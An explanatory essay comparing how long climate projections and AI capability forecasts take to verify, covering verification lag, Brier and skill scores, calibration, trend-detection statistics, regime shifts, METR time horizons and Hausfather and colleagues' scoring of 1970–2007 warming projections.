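# How Long Climate Projections and AI Forecasts Take to Check, and What Confidence Each Record Supports

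## What it means to check a long-range forecast

Climate scientists and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) both publish forecasts that reach decades ahead. Governments already plan around climate forecasts, and some companies and officials have begun to plan around AI forecasts. How much to trust either kind depends partly on its track record, which accumulates at very different speeds in the two fields.

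In 1975, when the world seemed to have been cooling for some decades, the geochemist Wallace Broecker published a projection of global temperature to 2010. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections in 1981 and 1988. A few more years of thermometer readings could not show whether any of these projections was right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared them with 35 years of temperatures for Broecker, 36 for Hansen's 1981 paper and 29 for the 1988 one. Most of the projections it evaluated were close to what happened.

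The AI forecast took about a year to check. In a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, forecasters predicted the best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, made up of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days to solve. When the survey opened, the best systems solved 2% of the problems. The median forecast was 40%. The best score at the deadline was 40.7%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark.

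Climate projections and AI forecasts have different limits as grounds for well-calibrated confidence about the long run. Climate projections have been tested on what people care about, decades of warming, but such tests are slow and there have been few of them. AI forecasts can be checked soon and often, although their record covers only a few years and may hold only for the methods that drove progress in that time.

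### Forecast horizon and verification lag

The *forecast horizon* is the time from a forecast's publication to the date it predicts. The *verification lag* is the time from publication until observations can be used to distinguish the forecast from competing ones. The two can differ by decades, though people often treat them as one quantity.

Warming projections take years to check because global temperature varies naturally from year to year, and Hausfather and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate a projection until its warming can be distinguished from that variation. How long this takes depends on what the projection is compared with. Suppose one model projects 0.20°C of warming per decade and another 0.25°C. After ten years they differ by 0.05°C, less than the roughly 0.1°C by which single years commonly stray from the trend. After thirty years they differ by 0.15°C. Telling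 the first model apart from a forecast of no warming is much quicker, because those two differ by 0.2°C after a decade. Even so, ten years is a short record. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, out of their main analysis because the data up to 2017 could support only limited conclusions about it.

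Researchers can check part of a long projection before it ends. For example, they can compare the first twenty years of a hundred-year projection with observations. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave a best estimate of about 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030, which implies about 0.55°C by 2010 if warming is linear. The climate scientists David Frame and Dáithí Stone made the comparison at that halfway point, and The Conversation's *20 years on, climate change predictions have come true* gives the observed figure as about 0.39°C. That much warming was enough to rule out a forecast of no change, but not enough to show that the IPCC had the rate right.

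Milestone forecasts can have the opposite mismatch, because a milestone may be reached long before the forecast's target date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, economists and other specialists. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel gave probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The experts' median probability for 2040 was 60%. On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an AI-generated solution to the problem about fluid flow, with a version that a computer can check line by line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize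 Problems* (2026) reported it the same day. The forecast for 2040 could therefore be checked after about a year.

A second of the seven was solved soon afterwards. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was still in the 2040s in July and was about 2035 just before the announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that many forecasters there do not regularly update their forecasts, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

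A question about whether a milestone will be reached by 2040 can resolve yes on any day until then, but it can resolve no only at the end of 2040. Someone who graded a batch of such questions in 2026, and counted only those with answers, would count only yeses and conclude that the forecasters had been too cautious, even if their probabilities were perfect. Benchmark forecasts have the same problem because the best score so far can only rise. While the 2024 survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model, o3, with a reported FrontierMath score of 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) noted in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score alone exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. That median was shown to be too low within weeks, while a forecast that was too high could not have been proved wrong until December 2025. The close match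 between 40% and 40.7% is therefore partly due to people who answered late.

Official confirmation can also come years after an event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a generalist whom tournament organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests), interprets the Millennium question to mean that a problem is solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem that humans had solved before. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot pass before September 2028, so on Mayland's reading the question "by 2027?" will resolve as "no", although the mathematics was done in 2026.

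Some forecasts can never be checked. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, in which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to learn from old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, found that many were too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it included no standard of reliability. For other forecasts, the necessary statistics conflict or do not exist. Short-range forecasts can also become impossible to check. The 2024 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models persuade people too well, but the company dropped that category in April 2025, so the question has no answer.

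### Predictions and projections

By 2010, the IPCC's 1990 estimate was 0.16°C higher than the measured temperature. Its models may have had a fault in their physics that made the Earth too sensitive to greenhouse gases. Or the sensitivity may have been right, and the IPCC assumed that people would emit more greenhouse gas than they did.

Climate scientists distinguish a *prediction*, a claim about what will happen, from a *projection*, a claim about what will happen if certain drivers follow an assumed path. The drivers enter a model as *forcing*, a change in the Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the climate system and is measured in watts per square metre. Extra greenhouse gas is a positive forcing because it lets less heat escape to space. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output are also forcings.

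In their 1988 paper, Hansen and colleagues ran one climate model with three paths of forcing: a high one (Scenario A), a middle one that they considered perhaps the most plausible (Scenario B), and a low one that assumed drastic cuts in emissions (Scenario C). They did not forecast which path the world would take. That depends on population, technology and economic growth, and Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to get those right. They therefore score each projection on whether temperature rose as fast as projected, and on whether it rose as much as the model implied *for the forcing that actually occurred*. Scenario B did poorly on the first test and well on the second, largely because its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing.

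When a conditional forecast turns out wrong, its author can always blame the condition. For climate projections, that explanation can be checked, because other researchers estimate the actual forcing from observations, independently of the old models, and anyone can compare it with the forcing a projection assumed. Without those estimates, we would learn almost nothing from a projection that missed.

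The FrontierMath question set no conditions, so respondents had to allow for everything that might affect the result, including things that have little to do with the technology. On another benchmark in the same survey, a test of cybersecurity skill, several people forecast low scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones. If a forecast like that is wrong, an observer learns little about how well the forecaster understands AI progress, because the forecast combines a view of the technology with a view of what companies will publish.

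### Accuracy, skill and calibration

*Accuracy* is the closeness of forecasts to outcomes. For a temperature or a test score it is a simple difference. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q but reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

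Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027 and an 80% chance that it would do so by 2040. Suppose the Clay Institute accepts the Navier–Stokes proof some time after 2027 and before 2040. The first question then resolves "no" and scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, while the second resolves "yes" and scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04. The average is about 0.02, which is excellent. If the date of the proof itself had decided both questions, the first would score (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 and the average would be 0.50, twice as bad as answering 50% to both questions. Mayland answered the question as he understood its rules and deserves the good score, but anyone who read his 2% as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

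*Skill* is accuracy relative to a simple baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that is only as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Hausfather and colleagues used a baseline of no temperature change. If a model projects 0.25°C of warming per decade and the world warms by 0.20°C, the model's error is 0.05, the baseline's error is 0.20, and the skill score is 0.75. The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline instead extended an existing trend of 0.18°C per decade, its error would be only 0.02, and the same model would score −1.5. "No change" was a reasonable baseline in 1975, when there was no recent warming to extend, but it is easy to beat for a projection made in 2007. Open Philanthropy found that most old long-range forecasts can't be compared with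 a baseline, so we can't tell whether the successful ones were hard or trivial to get right.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events that she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without any skill at telling one question from another. For example, if thirty of a hundred questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Probabilities generally matched event rates, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

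A projection that gives only a single number cannot be included in such a tally, because it has no stated probability. A modeller who projects warming of 0.25°C per decade may be almost certain of being within 0.05°C of the truth or may think the chance is only 50%, and the projection would be the same. If the world then warms by 0.20°C per decade, the projection was fairly accurate, but the result doesn't show whether the modeller had the right degree of confidence. Hansen's three scenarios, which look like a range of uncertainty on a chart, cannot be included either, because nobody assigned a probability to the range between them. The 40% for FrontierMath has the same limitation, because it is a predicted test score, the median of many people's answers, and not a probability.

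The accuracy of early warming projections is only indirect evidence of calibration. It can show that the models captured something real, but readers have to judge for themselves how confident to be in projections for 2080.

### Short and long questions in both fields

Climate scientists also make forecasts that can be checked quickly. Every December, Britain's Met Office publishes a forecast of the next year's global temperature, which anyone can check twelve months later. AI forecasters also make many forecasts that will take decades to check. The people who forecast FrontierMath results for 2025 also gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes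 a LEAP round in which panellists forecast both near-term progress on a measure of how long a task AI can complete and AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Broecker's projection and the FrontierMath forecast therefore differ as much in how long they take to check as in their field. In either field, a successful short-range forecast may rest on knowledge that is of little use for long-range ones. Next year's global temperature depends heavily on whether the tropical Pacific is in its warm El Niño phase, which hardly matters for the temperature in 2080. Next year's FrontierMath score depends on how fast a few companies improve their models at hard problems with checkable answers. The date of high-level machine intelligence also depends on whether that ability carries over to the other work people do for a living.

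## How much a track record can show: the statistics

The time needed to check a warming projection depends mostly on the rate of warming, about 0.2°C per decade, and the yearly variation, about 0.1°C. A similar calculation for AI forecasts gives a much shorter time. But even when we can check a forecast quickly, we may learn little about later ones, because forecasts made in the same period tend to be wrong in the same direction.

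### Why a warming trend takes decades to check

Suppose that temperature follows a straight line plus yearly noise, and that each year's noise is independent of every other year's. The usual way to estimate the slope is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the data. Years near the ends of the record affect the slope most. If the noise has standard deviation s, the variance of the estimated slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances, in years, from the middle of the record. For n consecutive years that sum is n(n² − 1)/12, so

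Standard error of the trend = s × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With s = 0.1°C, the standard error is about 0.11°C per decade after 10 years, 0.04 after 20 and 0.02 after 30, so ten years of data can't distinguish warming of 0.2°C per decade from 0.3°C. Separating those rates by two standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, requires n(n² − 1) to reach 4,800, which takes 17 years.

Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017) simplified the formula. Detecting a yearly trend b takes about 3.6 × (s/b)^(2/3) years. The same approximation works for a difference between two trends, with b as the difference. Halving b makes the wait about 1.6 times as long. Distinguishing 0.20°C per decade from no warming takes about 11 years, while distinguishing it from 0.25°C per decade takes about 27.

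These times are optimistic, because if the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the estimate will fall short of the threshold about half the time. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) replaces the 2 with 3.3 to give a 90% chance of detection. That raises the 17 years to 24.

The noise is also correlated from year to year. Warm years tend to follow warm years, partly because the ocean responds slowly, and a run of them can look like a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that if the correlation between one year's noise and the next is φ, the time needed to detect a trend grows by a factor of about ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))^(1/3). A correlation of 0.3 would lengthen 24 years to 29, and a correlation of 0.5 would lengthen it to 34. A sudden shift in the data, from a new instrument or a volcanic eruption, can add as much as 50% to the detection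 time.

Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere show the same pattern. In *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes* (2011), Santer, Mears and colleagues fitted trends to every 10-year and 20-year period between 1979 and 2010. In one dataset, the 10-year trends ranged from −0.05 to +0.44°C per decade, while the 20-year trends all lay between 0.15 and 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from about 1 for 10-year trends to more than 3.9 for 32-year trends. They concluded that identifying human influence on these temperatures takes at least 17 years of data. The match with the 17 years above is a coincidence, because they compared warming with natural variability, while the earlier figure comes from comparing two rates of warming.

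### When a change emerges from the noise

Climate scientists call the point at which a signal stands out from natural variability its *time of emergence*. Li and colleagues note that many studies define it as the point when the accumulated change exceeds some multiple of the noise, usually between one and three, while their own method requires the trend to be statistically significant. Under any definition, a signal is relatively easy to detect in the global average. Local signals can be harder to detect. Li and colleagues used a climate model to estimate that a winter trend of 0.2°C per decade near London would take 41 years to emerge, because winter temperatures there vary by about 0.6°C.

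Researchers now dispute whether warming has sped up from about 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for changes in the warming rate in four global temperature records. In one of them, the best-fitting trend was 0.19°C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.29 from 2013 to 2023. The later rate would have had to be at least 0.39 to be statistically distinguishable from the earlier one. The simple formula gives a similar answer, since the standard error after 11 years is about 0.1°C per decade and the rates would have to differ by two standard errors, or about 0.2. A model that ignored the correlation between years produced several spurious changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012.

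Reducing the noise shortens the wait. In the formula, halving s cuts the 17 years to 11. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from global temperature. The adjusted data showed a change in the warming rate in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five datasets. The unadjusted data fell short of 95% confidence, even with 2024 included.

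Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the method generally sound but notes that the statistical tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. He also compared trends in climate model runs, which averaged 0.18°C per decade for 2000–2012 and 0.30 for 2013–2025, but individual runs varied so much that the ranges for the two periods overlapped. The acceleration is probably real, since the models also project one around now, but its size is uncertain. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the current rate at 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade, depending on the dataset, when they fitted a smooth curve to the adjusted data, and at 0.34 to 0.42 when they fitted two straight lines. Both fits reject a constant rate, but they imply quite different temperatures for 2050.

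Projections that start out alike take even longer to tell apart. In *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020) simulated temperatures under different emissions paths, and counted two paths as distinguishable once two-thirds of the simulations showed a significant difference. A very high path and a low one became distinguishable in 2035. The low path and a moderate one, which began to diverge around 2025, became distinguishable only in 2046. Filtering out annual variability can help here too. It brought the date forward from 2035 to 2030 in a similar comparison of a high and a low path, reported in *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*.

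### Why AI growth rates separate sooner

The research group METR measures AI ability by a *task time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months and another expects it to double every four. After a year, the first expects it to be 3.3 times as long and the second 8 times, so their forecasts already differ by a factor of 2.4.

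One new model isn't enough to tell the two forecasts apart, because each measurement is imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The error is about a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. A trend fitted to several models is more precise. If developers release ten models at even intervals over a year, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the trend formula gives a standard error of about 0.55 doublings per year. The two forecasts differ by 1.3 doublings per year, which is more than two standard errors. With only five models in the year, the difference is less than two standard errors, but a second year of releases at the same pace raises it well above two.

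The real record has grown about that quickly. In its first report, in March 2025, METR suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls that estimate pretty speculative because it relied on six data points. By January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. For models released since 2023, it estimated 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which includes four months but not seven.

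The assumption of independent errors is weaker here than it looks, because every model attempts the same tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Testing more models on the old tasks would not have revealed how much the estimate depended on the choice of tasks. The size of the error also varies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the test had few tasks that long.

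### How much one outcome shows about calibration

Checking a forecast quickly doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster's confidence is justified. Two forecasters might both publish 90% intervals, which are ranges they expect to contain the outcome nine times in ten. The first forecaster's ranges contain it that often, but the second is overconfident, and only 70% of his ranges do.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an outcome inside a forecaster's interval supports the hypothesis that she is calibrated. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here, the probability of such a hit is 0.9 if she is calibrated and 0.7 if she is not, so the ratio is about 1.3 to 1. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, one hit raises the chance that she is calibrated to 56%. Ten independent hits in a row raise the ratio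 to about 12 to 1 and the chance to 93%.

A miss counts for more than a hit, because an overconfident forecaster is three times as likely to miss (0.3) as a calibrated one (0.1). In ten forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's most likely result is nine hits and one miss, which favours calibration by only about 3 to 1. Eight hits and two misses slightly favour overconfidence. If a forecaster's intervals are right, it takes about 26 independent forecasts on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of calibration. It takes about 80 if the alternative is 80% coverage instead of 70%.

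A single correct long-range projection is therefore weak evidence about the modeller's calibration, even if the modeller published an interval. Independence between forecasts matters just as much. If one surprise would have put all ten outcomes outside their intervals, and its absence put them all inside, then ten hits are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds stay at 1.3 to 1.

### Forecasts that share their errors

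Most real forecasts are partly dependent on one another. A *regime* is a period in which the same causes drive a trend, so forecast errors within it tend to be in the same direction. If a new training method suddenly makes AI systems better at mathematics, programming and science, forecasters who didn't expect it will have predicted too little progress in all three.

A simple model treats each forecast's error as the sum of three parts. One is the forecaster's average bias across all regimes, such as a general tendency to forecast too low. Another is a shift that affects every forecast in a regime, with variance τ² from one regime to the next. The last belongs to the individual forecast and has variance σ². If n forecasts fall evenly across R regimes, their average error is an estimate of the average bias, with

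Variance of the estimate = τ²/R + σ²/n

Adding forecasts within a regime reduces only the second term. Suppose τ = 1 and σ = 2, so that individual errors are larger than regime shifts. A hundred forecasts in one regime give a variance of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, and even a million would leave it at about 1. Twenty forecasts spread across five regimes give 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The hundred forecasts therefore provide about as much information about the average bias as five independent ones, and the twenty provide about as much as twelve.

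The next regime will bring its own shift, which no past record contains, so its variance τ² must be added. The total variance is then 2.04 for the hundred forecasts and 1.4 for the twenty. If the latest regime continues, however, the hundred forecasts give the better estimate, because they all come from that regime and their average estimates its bias with a variance of only 0.04. The average of the twenty is much less accurate, because sixteen of them come from regimes that have ended.

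| Past record | Variance for the average bias | Variance for the bias if the latest regime continues | Variance for the bias in a new regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 forecasts in one regime | 1.04 | 0.04 | 2.04 |
| 20 forecasts across five regimes | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

With these numbers, the twenty forecasts are the better guide only if the chance of a new regime before the target date is above 60%. Giving more weight to the recent ones would lower that threshold a little. A large recent record is therefore usually the better guide for a forecast about next year, but it may not be for a forecast decades ahead.

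The larger danger of a one-regime record is overconfidence. Someone with the hundred forecasts might compute a standard error of 0.2 from the scatter among them and give a 90% interval of about 0.33 either side of the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that interval has only about an 18% chance of containing the bias in the next regime. She couldn't detect this problem from her data, because τ measures differences between regimes and she has seen only one. With five regimes, she could estimate τ only roughly. Even if she knew each regime's bias exactly, the 95% interval for τ² would run from about a third of her estimate to about eight times it.

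The model assumes that forecasts are spread evenly across regimes. When they aren't, the largest regime dominates the average. With 80 forecasts in one regime and 5 in each of four others, the variance for the average bias is 0.69, higher than for the 20 evenly divided forecasts. The model also treats the next regime as a draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows if the next regime differs in kind from all of them, as fully automated AI research might, and it may be smaller if forecasters learn from each regime and correct their methods.

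### How errors grow with the horizon

Even within one regime, a small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a forecast that looks far enough ahead. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days. Over one year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 10.6 at the faster rate and 4.8 at the slower, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.2. They differ by a factor of about 50 over five years and nearly 3,000 over ten. This rapid divergence makes AI growth forecasts unreliable far ahead, but it also makes them quick to check, because the two rates soon give clearly different results.

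An error in the growth rate affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 2.9 years at the faster rate and 4.4 at the slower. The error in the date grows only in proportion to how far away the date is, so a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 50 about how capable AI will be in five years and still be fairly close about when it will reach a given level. Forecasting dates has this advantage only if the growth rate stays constant. If the rate changes by an independent random amount each year, the typical error in the logarithm of the level is about 20 times as large after ten years as after one, compared with 10 times for a fixed error in the rate.

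Errors in a warming trend add up more slowly. A standard error of 0.02°C per decade, from thirty years of data, grows to about 0.1°C over the next fifty years. Warming is close to linear because, as Lenssen explains, temperature responds to the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. An exponential rise in carbon dioxide therefore produces roughly linear warming. The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in projected emissions. If carbon dioxide causes 1.8°C of warming by the time its concentration doubles, the middle of the likely range that Lenssen uses, then a 10% error in the projected concentration changes the projected temperature by only about 0.25°C. But an error in the 1.8°C figure itself changes the projected warming by the same percentage.

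### How many regimes each record contains

Judged by the warming rate, the 17 climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored all belong to one regime, so the climate record doesn't cover more regimes than the AI record just because it is longer. Beaulieu and colleagues examined temperatures back to 1850, and in their preferred model they found a single change in the warming rate, around 1970. All 17 projections date from 1970 or later.

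The projections also cover overlapping periods, so the same El Niños and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo affected the temperatures used to score several of them. Fewer than three separate 17-year periods fit between 1970 and 2017. Seventeen successful projections would therefore be much weaker evidence than seventeen independent successes, just as a hundred AI forecasts for the same December would be weaker evidence than a hundred forecasts from different decades.

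The climate regime has at least lasted a long time. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, then T years without one rule out rates above about 3/T per year at 95% confidence. For the period from 1970 to 2023, the limit is about 6% per year, compared with 60% for a trend that has lasted five years. Even the 6% limit allows a two-thirds chance of a break within the next twenty years. The calculation also assumes that a break would have been noticed, but the dispute about acceleration shows that one could go undetected for a decade. In AI, a break shows up sooner, and METR's figures suggest that there has already been one.

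Trust in long-range warming projections should therefore depend on whether regime shifts affect the part of the forecast that matters, as well as on the number of successes. Foster and Rahmstorf cite estimates that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in the 2000s and 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because cleaner air contained fewer particles that reflect sunlight. A forecast that only extended the temperature trend would miss such a change, but a physical model given the new forcing might capture it. Researchers can remove much of this shared error by scoring projections against the forcing that actually occurred, which makes τ in the variance model smaller without waiting for another regime.

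## Warming projections from 1970 to 2007 scored against later temperatures

Hausfather and colleagues scored 17 projections. Ten passed the test of warming over time, and 14 passed the test that allows for actual forcing. These results are the most direct evidence that climate models can project decades of warming, although some of the projections succeeded partly because their errors cancelled out.

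### Choosing and scoring the projections

The researchers searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected global temperature for at least two dates and also gave a path for forcing, or at least for carbon dioxide. Eleven papers qualified, and they contained 14 projections because Hansen's 1981 paper supplied two and his 1988 paper three. Three more projections come from the IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. The researchers scored the IPCC's 2007 projection separately.

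The sample excludes any scientist who expected dust or a natural cycle to cool the planet and published no figures for carbon dioxide. The scores therefore cover only models built around greenhouse gases, which may have done better than 1970s climate forecasters as a group.

The researchers scored each projection only against temperatures from after its publication, because modellers can adjust the uncertain parts of a model until it reproduces the past, which makes a good match to past temperatures weaker evidence than a good forecast. Each test ended in 2017, when the forcing estimates ended, or earlier if the projection stopped sooner. The researchers used five temperature records: those of NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Britain's Hadley Centre with the University of East Anglia, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the scientists Cowtan and Way. The comparison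 makes modelled warming look about 7% faster than it should, because the models report air temperature everywhere while the records use water temperature at sea.

For the second test, the researchers calculated an *implied transient climate response* (implied TCR), which is warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

Implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre, and ΔT/ΔF is the slope of a line fitted to temperature against human-caused forcing. The researchers left out volcanic and solar forcing because temperature does not respond immediately and fully to a sudden change such as an eruption.

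The IPCC's 1990 projection shows how the measure works. It assumed human-caused forcing would grow by 1.6 watts per square metre between 1990 and 2017, but forcing grew by about 1.1, according to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report. The projection's best estimate of 1.1°C of warming by 2030 implies about 0.74°C by 2017 if warming is linear, so its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.74 / 1.6, or about 1.7°C. The world warmed by roughly 0.5°C by 2017, which gives 3.7 × 0.5 / 1.1, also about 1.7°C. The 1990 models therefore responded to forcing about as strongly as the real climate did, and the report projected too much warming mainly because it assumed too much forcing.

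A projection passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Skill compares a projection's error with that of the no-change baseline, so a projection with a skill of 0.69 missed the observed warming by about 31%.

### The scores

The average skill was 0.69 on both measures. The table lists the scores of ten of the projections and shows whether those that failed were too high or too low.

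| Projection | Scored to | Skill, warming over time | Skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 (too high) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 2000 | 0.19 (too low) | 0.42 (too low) |
| Broecker, 1975 | 2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 2017 | 0.76 (too high) | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1981, main scenario | 2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 2017 | 0.38 (too high) | 0.81 |
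| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 2017 | 0.48 (too high) | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 2017 | 0.66 (too low) | 0.28 (too high) |
| IPCC, 1990 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Of the seven projections that failed on warming over time, four were too warm and three too cool, so the models had no consistent bias. Rasool and Schneider's projection scored worst. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, attributes this to physics they left out, including some of the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider pointed out the problem himself in 1975, and the model he published with Thompson in 1981 did far better.

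The number of passes, which people usually quote, is a poor measure of accuracy because a pass means only that the data could not rule a projection out. Schneider and Thompson's projection failed on warming over time with a skill score of 0.76, while the IPCC's 1990 report passed with 0.63. Schneider and Thompson's projection had nine more years of data, which narrowed the uncertainty and made the test harder to pass. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy, commented under Schmidt's article that the IPCC's successive predictions were inconsistent with one another and so could not all be right. He has a point, since the 1990 report projected warming nearly twice as fast as the 1995 report did, and both passed.

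The rise from 10 passes to 14 may be partly because the implied TCR test was easier to pass. Nobody knows exactly how much sunlight air pollution reflected in past decades, so the researchers used a thousand estimates of the real forcing, which widened the intervals for implied TCR. Adjusting for forcing raised the skill of eight projections, lowered that of another eight and left one unchanged. Manabe's 1970 projection passed both tests, but the adjustment lowered its skill from 0.84 to 0.51, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.94.

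The typical error of about 30% is a better guide to how far to trust a projection for 2080 than the number of projections that passed. Some of that error comes from natural variability, which matters less over longer periods.

### Hansen's three scenarios

Scenario B, the middle path, projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. It also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly from methane and halocarbons (industrial gases that include the refrigerants restricted by the 1987 Montreal Protocol).

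If warming is proportional to forcing, 27% too much forcing produces 27% too much warming. Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by the forcing ratio of 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing. Its implied-TCR skill is therefore 0.79. The forcing error accounts for slightly more than half of the excess warming. The remaining 21% is within the uncertainty, so the projection passes.

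The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, published *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It’s Cracked up to Be*, in which Patrick Michaels stands by his earlier finding that Hansen's model substantially over-forecast warming. Scenarios A and B did project substantially too much warming, but that doesn't show the model was far too sensitive to greenhouse gases, because the forcing in Scenario A grew almost twice as fast as the real forcing.

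Scenario C, by contrast, projected too little warming but has an implied TCR that is too high, because its forcing stops growing around 2000. The oceans take decades to catch up with a change in forcing, so the surface keeps warming after forcing levels off. Suppose forcing grows by 0.5 watts per square metre and then levels off, when the world has warmed by 0.2°C. The implied TCR is then 3.7 × 0.2 / 0.5, or about 1.5°C. If the surface warms by another 0.1°C while forcing stays constant, the implied TCR rises to about 2.2°C, although the model has not changed.

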